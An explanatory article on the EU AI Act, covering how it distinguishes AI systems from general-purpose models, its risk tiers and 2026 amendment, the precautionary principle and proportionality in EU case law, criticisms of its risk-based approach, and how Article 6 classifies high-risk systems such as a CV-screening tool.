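# The EU's precautionary, risk-based rules for high-risk AI and for the safety of AI models

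## The AI Act in outline

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states directly, so national parliaments do not have to pass their own laws first. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates, the last in August 2028.

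According to its preamble, the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and to maintain a single market in which a company can sell the same AI product throughout the EU. Some member states had already begun to explore national rules, and differences between those rules would have made it harder to sell across borders. The Act therefore puts duties on companies and also stops member states from further restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to.

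### Systems and models

An AI system is a working product or service, and an AI model is the trained component inside it. The AI Act sets different rules for each, and these apply from different dates, so a claim about what the Act requires is unclear unless it specifies whether it concerns systems or models.

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The main criterion is inference. A payroll program that only executes rules its programmers wrote falls outside the definition, while a program that learned from past data which invoices look fraudulent falls inside it.

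*Zooming in on AI*, a law firm's note on JD Supra, observes that the Act has no general definition of "AI model". The closest it comes is in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that guide interpretation but impose no duties by themselves. According to *Recital 97*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that paragraph, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. For example, when people use a large language model through a chat application, the language model is the model and the application is the system.

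The Act does define one kind of model, the general-purpose AI model. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German network regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur), contrasts this with a model trained only to spot faulty components on a production line. That model is specialised, so the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not apply to it.

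The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both can be estimated for a system because it has a particular use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can unfairly shut people out of work, while software that recommends films mostly cannot. But a general-purpose model has no single use to judge. The same model may end up in the recruitment tool, the film service and many other products, most of which do not exist when its developer finishes training it.

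Some dangers also come from the model itself, whatever product it is used in. The European Commission's examples are lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and unintended problems in controlling autonomous models. The Act calls such dangers systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It measures those capabilities against the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the technology advances. The definition also takes into account a model's reach in the EU market.

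### Providers, deployers and the moment the law takes hold

In a hypothetical case, an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and licenses it to a software firm. The firm builds a tool on the model that ranks CVs, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain, whose personnel department uses it to choose whom to interview.

The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. An applicant who asks a chatbot at home to polish her CV is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

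The tool's intended purpose is the use for which its provider designs and describes it, as shown in the provider's instructions for use, technical documentation and advertising. A firm that markets its tool for screening applicants cannot easily claim later that it intended the tool for something else.

A system comes under most of the Act's rules when it is placed on the market or put into service. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use in the EU, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. If the supermarket chain had written the CV tool itself and never sold it, the chain would still have put a system into service, and would be both its provider and its deployer.

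Under the Act, only AI systems can be "put into service"; models cannot. The Act's definition of a provider requires a model to be on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product and supplies that product also counts as having placed the model on the market. This difference between systems and models underlies the dispute over models that a laboratory is still testing in-house.

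### The levels of the Act

Official summaries usually present the rules for AI systems as a pyramid, with banned practices at the top. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine of these, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of internet or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate either realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The legal text has a separate clause for each, but the Commission counts them as one practice. A provider breaks the ban if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it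 is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator can therefore be illegal to sell even if its maker never wanted it used this way.

High-risk systems are the tier below the banned ones, and they are legal only if they meet mandatory requirements. A system is high-risk either because it is connected to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Those uses include scoring exams, credit scoring and sorting CVs, so the software firm in the example is the provider of a high-risk system.

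Transparency duties form the next level. People should be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as such. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

All other AI systems fall into the lowest tier, which the Parliament's briefing labels "not regulated". That label is nearly right, but data protection, consumer and employment law still apply, and the Act itself places one light duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems, who must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Until the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended article does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

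The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, outside the risk pyramid. All providers of these models have some duties, mainly documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model must follow both this chapter's rules for the model and the rules for whichever level of the pyramid fits the chatbot's use.

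### The product-safety template

The high-risk rules make more sense as product law than as a law about algorithms. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices through a common method. The current form of that method is the New Legislative Framework, a set of general acts from 2008 and 2019. The Act's preamble places the high-risk rules within that framework.

The Act sets out its requirements in broad terms. For instance, it requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't specify a figure for a CV-screening tool. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies fill in the detail by writing harmonised standards. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start from the assumption that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.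 A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by its own means that its system meets those requirements.

Before sale, the system undergoes a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body, so the firm with the CV tool would assess its own system. It would then affix the CE marking, which also appears on products such as kettles.

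Supervision continues after the sale. The provider must monitor the system in use, correct problems and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can order a system off the market. If the provider makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, it counts as a substantial modification and the provider must repeat the assessment.

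The product-safety method suits a surgical robot rather well. It suits a CV-screening tool less well, because the typical harm is an unfair rejection that the applicant may never learn about, and discrimination is harder to test for than a fire risk. Software may also keep learning after delivery, unlike a household appliance. The drafters knew this, and the requirements address problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. But the drafters chose to extend an existing method to fundamental rights rather than invent a new one.

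The template largely does not apply to general-purpose models. No such model needs a CE marking or a conformity assessment before release. A voluntary Code of Practice takes the place of standards, but the amending regulation states that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission submitted its proposal on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The proposal sorted risks into unacceptable, high and limited. The Council (the member states' governments) and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, which helps to explain why that chapter reads like a separate law within the Act.

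According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was signed on 13 June and appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, including the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III. By late 2025 the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI.

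The Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to the regulation and the Parliament's adopted text (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The Parliament's briefing wrongly gives 29 May as the date the amendment passed. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III would have started.

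The table shows the current main dates, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended articles.

| Date | What starts to apply | Systems or models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first eight prohibitions | Systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on supervisory bodies | Mainly models |
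| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application, including those for general-purpose models | Both |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | Systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III | Systems |
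| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under Annex I | Systems |

In December 2026, no provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, but providers of general-purpose models have had duties for sixteen months. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

If a provider lawfully places even one unit of a given type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's bans also apply to older systems.

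### Who supervises what

The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Office is not a separate agency, and every reference to it in the Act legally counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission explains that its powers to enforce the duties for these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves.

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which by default supervise AI systems. These authorities deal with the software firm and the supermarket chain in the example. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU watchdog, supervises systems that the EU's own institutions use.

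The 2026 amendment widened the exceptions. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also supervises systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. If the laboratory in the example had sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool, while a national authority would still supervise a rival tool that an outside firm built on the same model. The supermarket chain would answer to its national authority in both cases, because the Office supervises deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

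National authorities supervise some AI systems even when one company made both the system and the model it runs on. These include AI in products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and banks provide. Where the AI Office has exclusive charge, a national authority that suspects an infringement cannot take the case itself. It sends the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

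## The precautionary principle and proportionality

The product-safety method works best on dangers that engineers already understand. The rules for lifts, for example, are based on long experience of how lifts fail. Nobody had comparable experience with AI, and the Commission acknowledged while preparing the AI Act that robust evidence of harm was scarce. In such situations, the precautionary principle in EU law allows public authorities to take protective measures before science has established how likely or how serious a harm is.

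Supporters and critics of the AI Act both often call it precautionary. In EU law, the precautionary principle comes with a procedure and a set of conditions, and parts of the Act fit these badly.

### From the environment to health

*The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) traces the precautionary principle to German and Swedish environmental law. The principle spread through international conferences on the North Sea and reached the UN's Rio Declaration in 1992. In the EU treaties, it appears in the title on the environment, now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EUR-Lex official summary, *The precautionary principle*). The treaty does not define it, but lists it separately from the principle that preventive action should be taken. Lawyers usually distinguish the two by saying that prevention deals with established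 dangers and precaution with suspected ones.

The courts extended the principle to health. In a 1998 judgment on the export ban on British beef during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, the Court of Justice held that the EU institutions may protect human health without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the main official guide to the subject, quotes this judgment.

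Two cases about animal feed then tested how far this went. In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission for four antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors used the same drugs on people, and the Council feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to humans. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the largest supplier of another, bacitracin zinc, in the European Economic Area. Both companies challenged the decision in court.

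The scientific evidence did not clearly support the Council's ban. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health from virginiamycin in Denmark, which had banned the drug on its territory. The committee added that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. On bacitracin zinc, the Council acted without any opinion from the committee. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) nevertheless refused to suspend the ban while the companies' cases were pending, ruling that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. The court upheld the ban in September 2002.

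The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) explains why the precautionary principle, a principle of environmental policy, applied to farming. Environmental policy aims, among other things, to protect human health, and the treaty makes the requirements of that policy part of all other EU policies. Under the judgment, authorities do not have to prove that a risk is real, but they may not act on "mere conjecture", and the scientific data available at the time must adequately support their suspicion. They also may not insist on zero risk, because no one can prove that an additive will never do harm. Within those limits, the institutions decide how much risk is too much for society. The Council's case was stronger because it had been selective, leaving on the market the antibiotics that doctors did not use and that were not known to cause resistance to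 the ones they did.

Politicians may also overrule their scientific advisers, but under the Pfizer judgment they must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice. Segnana thinks this division of labour is right, because scientists can say what is known about a risk but have no mandate to decide whether society should bear it.

Italy invoked the precautionary principle in the Monsanto Agricoltura case of 2003. It had suspended trade in foods made from certain genetically modified maize after an Italian institute found traces of modified protein in the maize flour, although the institute saw no danger to health. The European Court of Justice's *The mere presence of residues of transgenic protein in novel foods* (2003) explains that a safeguard clause in EU food law allowed such a temporary suspension even where a full risk assessment was impossible. But the state needed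 detailed grounds and could not rely on unverified suppositions.

All of these cases concerned health, so applying the principle to a recruitment tool that unfairly rejects job applicants would go further than any of them did.

### The Commission's procedure

The Communication of 2000 is a set of guidelines that does not change the treaties or other legislation. It still has some legal force, because EU courts check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines. Parliament and the Council can pass a law that departs from it, so it serves here as a standard for assessing the AI Act, not as a test of the Act's validity.

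The procedure begins when someone identifies a possible harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate it as completely as they can, in four parts. They identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are and how these vary with the dose, estimate how many people are exposed to it, and combine these findings into an overall estimate of the risk. For a food additive, each part has an established method. For a CV-screening tool, it is easy to name the hazard, discrimination, and to count the applicants, but there is no dose to which the effects can be related.

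The European Commission also asks the scientists to report how reliable their assessment is, which gaps remain and what assumptions they used to fill them. A lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction. Decision-makers should consider even a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

A government chooses an acceptable level of risk only after that, and the Commission calls this choice "an eminently political responsibility". The government may accept the risk, or it may fund research or warn the public instead of passing a law.

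If it does regulate, the measure must meet several conditions:

- It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, so regulators have to consider milder alternatives and may not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only adequate response.
- It must not discriminate, which means treating comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
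- It must be consistent with measures already taken in similar areas where the science is complete.
- Regulators must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. They may count more than money, and health weighs more than economic interests.
- They must review the measure as knowledge improves. It stays in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high, so the end date depends on research and not on the calendar.

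Who must supply the missing evidence depends on the product. EU law requires approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives, and treats them as dangerous until the company has done the research to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to show the danger. A precautionary measure may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but the European Commission insists on deciding this case by case, not as a general rule.

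Courts can annul a protective measure under the precautionary principle if the Commission has not compared its costs and benefits. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), judges upheld restrictions on three insecticides that endangered bees but annulled those on a fourth, fipronil, because the Commission had not first carried out an impact assessment. New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* quotes the court's finding that this omission "breached the precautionary principle".

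### How precautionary the AI Act is

Vargas and De Gregorio write that the EU's digital legislation of the past decade, in which they include the AI Act, does not formally invoke the precautionary principle. The Act's preamble refers instead to proportionality and a "risk-based approach". This omission proves little, because a legislator can act on a principle without citing it. A rule is precautionary if it responds to scientific uncertainty about a risk. Meeting the Communication's conditions would not be enough, since the Commission applies them to all risk management, including cases where the science is settled.

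Vargas and De Gregorio see an element of precaution in the Act's bans, but this seems doubtful for most of them. The EU outlawed social scoring because legislators consider it wrong, not because researchers were unsure of its effects, and the harm done by child sexual abuse material is beyond dispute. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools comes closer to precaution, since the preamble cites serious doubts about the science behind such systems, but those doubts are about whether the technology works at all.

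The bans do reasonably well on proportionality. Most of them cover a practice only in certain settings, and the 2026 ban on systems that generate intimate images does not apply to a provider that has reasonable safeguards, unless generating such images is the system's purpose. The bans do worse on weighing benefits and costs, because the Council and the Parliament added bans during the negotiations with little explanation. They are also hard to revise, because any change to the list requires new legislation.

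Duties that apply before sale are not necessarily precautionary. Manufacturers must test lifts before anyone rides in them, but the dangers of lifts are well known. The same is true of much of the AI that falls under the high-risk rules through existing product law, such as software in machinery. The CV tool is a mixed case. It is clear that software trained on biased hiring decisions can discriminate, but much less clear how often and how badly.

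The high-risk duties satisfy most of the Communication's conditions for responding to that uncertainty. They are milder than a ban because the provider can still sell the tool, and they are consistent with other EU product rules because they follow the same pattern. They less clearly meet the condition of equal treatment, because a CV tool launched before the duties start can escape requirements that apply to an identical tool launched later. Legislation commonly spares existing products, and this probably counts as an objective ground for the difference, though the applicant faces the same risk from either tool. A program that sorts CVs by rules its programmers wrote may fall outside the Act altogether, even if it rejects the same people.

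The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements, and authorities do not have to prove that the system is dangerous. At first sight, this seems to be the Act's most precautionary feature. Because it applies only to listed uses and products, it is consistent with the Commission's warning against a general reversal of the burden of proof. It is only loosely comparable to the rules for medicines, since a drug company must convince a public agency before it can sell a medicine, while the provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own product. The presumption of conformity also moves part of the burden back to the authorities.

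High-risk status by listed use is harder to defend under the Communication. A tool for ranking applicants is presumed to be risky because of the field it operates in, whatever its own record. This presumption is a recognisable form of precaution, but the scientific evaluation that should come first is thin. The Commission relied heavily on public consultation. Its admission that evidence was scarce is a statement of uncertainty, but does not replace estimates of how likely and how serious the harm is for each use. The condition of review is better met, because the Commission can add, change or remove listed uses without new legislation, and providers can argue that their own system poses no significant risk.

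The presumption based on training compute is the most clearly precautionary rule in the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Nobody has to show that the model has harmed anyone or could do so. The threshold is a substitute for knowledge that regulators lack when a new model appears. It triggers duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, which help to produce the missing evidence.

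The threshold is still a crude rule. A model just below it can be more capable than one just above it, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. The Act reduces this problem by letting providers contest the classification and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The Commission may also change the threshold or add other indicators as technology develops. This power meets the precautionary principle's condition of review only if the Commission uses it.

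### Regulating because of risk and scaling rules to risk

Much of the argument about the Act depends on what "risk-based" means, because people use the phrase in two senses. Vargas and De Gregorio draw on the legal scholar Julia Black to distinguish risk regulation from risk-based regulation. In risk regulation, the risk is the reason for the law, and the law sets how much of it is acceptable, as the EU's limit values for nitrogen dioxide in the air do. In risk-based regulation, the degree of risk determines how heavy the duties are and where supervisors look first. This can operate without anyone having decided what level of risk is acceptable.

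The AI Act combines precaution and proportionality. Its bans set the acceptable level of risk at zero. Its tiers scale duties to risk, but the law sets no equivalent of a limit value for high-risk systems and leaves the provider to judge much of what counts as acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after protective measures). This departs from the Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle, under which that judgement belongs to politicians. Vargas and De Gregorio describe it as shifting responsibility from public regulators to the companies they regulate, which hold the data and know how their systems work.

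Scaling rules to risk is one way to respect proportionality, a principle that binds all EU action. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. A protocol to the treaties also requires legislators to keep financial and administrative burdens as low as possible and in proportion to the aim. The preamble to the AI Act presents the Act's risk tiers as a way to keep its rules proportionate.

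EU courts test proportionality in stages, as the antibiotics litigation shows. A measure must be suitable for its aim. If several suitable measures exist, the legislator must choose the least burdensome. The measure's disadvantages must also not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court of First Instance treats cost-benefit analysis as one expression of the same principle in matters of risk.

Alpharma failed at each stage. It argued that farmers would give sick animals stronger antibiotics, but the court replied that the ban still reduced one source of resistance. The company then proposed a milder measure, ending the sale of antibiotics without a prescription. The court considered such sales a separate risk that the EU could also tackle. Alpharma's other milder proposal was to phase out the additive gradually, which the court rejected because resistance is almost irreversible once it develops,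 and a slow withdrawal would have let it spread.

The same questions apply to the Act's rules for the CV tool. Documentation and bias testing could plausibly reduce unfair rejections. Telling applicants that software ranked them would be a milder requirement, but they still couldn't see whether the ranking was biased. The rules are hardest to justify on their cost to small software firms, and whether that cost is proportionate depends on how much paperwork the standards eventually require.

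A court would be unlikely to strike the rules down as disproportionate. In *Alpharma* the judges said they would intervene only if a measure was "manifestly inappropriate". That case concerned agriculture, but EU courts give legislators similar freedom in other areas that involve complex political and economic choices. Proportionality therefore matters more for how authorities apply the Act, such as how many tests the AI Office can demand from a model provider, than for whether the Act remains in force.

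### The dispute over the risk-based approach

The law professor Martin Ebers argues that the AI Act is not truly risk-based. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, commissioned his study and published it in June 2024, according to CCIA Europe's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). The association calls the study independent. Its members have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but readers can check most of Ebers's claims against the text of the Act.

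Ebers claims that the Act looks at the risks of AI and neglects the benefits. This is partly true. When the Commission adds or changes a high-risk use, it must consider how large and how likely the system's benefits are, but only as one factor among several. Ebers wants benefits to count separately and be weighed against the risks. His claim is not very strong as a criticism of the Act's overall design. The Act leaves most AI systems almost free of duties, which suggests that legislators saw value in them, and EU courts have long given health more weight than economic interests.

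The criticism is stronger for individual products. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by the benefit to patients. Suppose a neural network detects tumours more accurately than any system whose reasoning doctors can follow. Under the medical device rules, its maker can argue that the accuracy outweighs the opacity. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently" transparent but does not clearly state whether better accuracy can make up for less transparency. Putting health before money does not settle the question, because either choice could harm patients.

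Ebers also argues that the high-risk categories lack empirical support. This is his best argument, because it relies on a standard the Commission set for itself in 2000. Precaution is meant for cases in which evidence is incomplete, and it justifies acting early, since waiting for statistics on discrimination by recruitment software would mean waiting until many people had suffered it. But it doesn't excuse a poor evaluation of the evidence that did exist, and it creates an obligation to collect more and adjust the list. So far the main change to the high-risk rules has been their postponement, which was not based on new findings about risk.

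Vargas and De Gregorio set out mainly to describe the EU's approach, but they come close to defending it. In their view, the EU chose a different standard from scientific risk assessment, rather than simply failing to carry one out. Pollution can be measured in micrograms per cubic metre, but algorithmic bias and loss of privacy have no agreed unit, and people reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. The EU therefore judges digital risks by their effect on fundamental rights and democracy, and uses the law to limit the power of companies that know far more than their regulators.

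This answers Ebers only in part. Deciding which harms matter is a value judgement, but legislators still need to find out where those harms occur. Researchers cannot determine by experiment how much unfairness is acceptable, but they can measure how often a tool rejects equally qualified women and men, and legislators could have relied on more work of that kind.

Rights advocates make the opposite objection. Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act abandons the rights-based approach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and so protects human rights less effectively. Leufer and Hidvegi also have a stake in the debate, since Leufer works for the digital rights organisation Access Now and Hidvegi led its European policy work for years.

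The reasoning behind this objection is that rights and risks work differently. A right is a minimum owed to each person, and an employer either has discriminated against an applicant or has not. Risk assessment adds up probabilities and harms across a population, and can accept a small chance of serious harm to a few people in return for a benefit to many. A CV tool might be fair on average and still shut out nearly every applicant with a particular disability. A system in the lower risk tiers can also violate someone's rights, even though the Act places hardly any duties on its provider.

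The objection isn't decisive, because the AI Act doesn't replace the law on rights. Data protection and equality law continue to apply to every AI system, so an applicant who suffers discrimination can sue under equality law whether or not the provider has met its duties under the Act. Some of the Act's own rules also work as rights do. The bans don't allow a provider to offset harm with benefits, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation.

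The contrast with the GDPR is also smaller than it looks. Vargas and De Gregorio treat the GDPR as the first example of the risk-based approach in EU digital law, since companies must assess the impact of data processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The EU had less choice in 2021 than critics sometimes suggest. It has a specific power to legislate on data protection but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the AI Act relies mainly on the power to regulate the single market.

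The remaining objection is practical and serious. A rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can use any right against it, and the provider holds the assessment that might reveal it. Vargas and De Gregorio concede that interference with rights may be significant before authorities act, and that those authorities depend on risk assessments made by the companies they supervise. The rights advocates' doubt that self-assessment will uncover violations is therefore better founded than their objection to sorting systems by risk.

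A third group thinks that the Act is not precautionary enough. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely this is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life, and they criticise the AI Act for not addressing the danger directly.

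They are right that extinction is not among the Act's stated concerns, but they give little weight to the chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties on systemic risk also cover problems in controlling autonomous models. Whether the EU could go further on precautionary grounds depends on *Alpharma*'s distinction between a risk with some scientific support and a purely hypothetical one. The views of a credible minority of scientists would count in favour of acting, as would test results showing dangerous capabilities in existing models. An argument based only on the size of the possible catastrophe would probably not satisfy an EU court, even if people are willing to accept only a tiny chance of extinction.

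## How a system is classified as high-risk

Ebers criticizes legislators for choosing the high-risk categories on thin evidence. A provider has to accept those categories and determine whether its product falls into one, using the test in Article 6 of the Act. The test covers AI systems, not models, and like the other high-risk rules, it does not apply yet.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, by February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until 19 May. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that this delay helped to speed the Digital Omnibus through. More than 110 European businesses had joined calls for a two-year pause, largely because they lacked guidance and standards.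 The software vendor Secure Privacy says the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. It had apparently not published one by early December.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from them, so the draft is the best available indication of how those authorities will classify a system.

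### What the system is for

Suppose the CV-screening tool from the earlier sections compares each CV with the job description and with data on past hires, scores the applicant, and shows the recruiter the five highest-scoring applicants. The recruiter can overrule it.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose. A firm can't take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class just by letting a recruiter overrule it, because that doesn't change the tool's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

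A disclaimer may not help either. If the firm's terms of service exclude recruitment but its advertising shows recruiters using the tool, the European Commission would go by the advertising. It would also treat an all-purpose assistant as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, especially where such uses are foreseeable. A court might not accept that reading, because the Act defines foreseeable misuse separately from intended purpose.

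### The product route

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. For example, software that finds tumours in scans is normally a medical device in its own right, and a notified body has to assess it.

Annex I has two parts. Section A lists New Legislative Framework laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, such as cars, trains and aircraft. A system in a Section B product can be classified as high-risk, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly. The EU instead has to write equivalent requirements into the law for that sector.

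In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An industrial robot maker's AI duties will therefore be in the machinery regulation, once the Commission has added them. These duties must apply by 2 August 2028.

The same amendment tried to narrow the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify. In a lift, the program that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would meet the definition, but the program that decides which car answers a call usually would not.

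The narrowing is limited, because any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. For example, the call-assignment program would be a safety component if a fault in it could make a lift car move with its doors open. The change is clearer for products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. These products no longer meet the second condition.

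The CV tool is not a product under any law in Annex I, so its provider moves on to Annex III.

### The listed uses

Annex III names eight areas and lists specific uses within each. The table gives one use per area, based on the European Commission's draft.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising a person's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping a water supply network safe |
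| Education and vocational training | Deciding who is admitted to a university |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential private and public services | Pricing a person's health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret the law |

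Only the listed uses count as high-risk, and most software in these areas falls outside them. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, excludes a program that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, because it does not select candidates. It also excludes a program that helps candidates adapt their own CVs to a vacancy, because the employer does not control it. Some listed uses cover only the assessment of natural persons, so software that rates only the creditworthiness of companies is not high-risk.

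In other respects the Commission reads the employment entry broadly. It takes the entry to cover a platform that ranks self-employed workers for customers. It also includes a system that decides which social media users see a job advertisement, since people who never see the advertisement can't apply.

The CV tool is easy to classify as high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, and the Commission's first example is a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. Although the recruiters make the final decision, the Commission considers the scores a primary input to it.

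Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. A police force that wants to use software to evaluate evidence still needs permission under other EU or national law.

### The exceptions and the profiling rule

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), which is meant for software that assists with an important decision without materially influencing it. The exceptions aren't available to systems that are high-risk through the product route. The provider must intend the system for at least one of these tasks:

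- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each child is applying for
- improving the result of finished human work, such as pointing out contradictions in a report without changing its conclusion
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as unusually harsh marking by one teacher, as long as the system does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
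- a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim without evaluating the claim.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these exceptions narrowly, because they exempt systems from rules that protect people's rights. It also regards the list as closed, so a provider can't obtain an exemption by proving that its system is harmless for some other reason. But a system that fits one of the descriptions can be exempt even if some risk remains.

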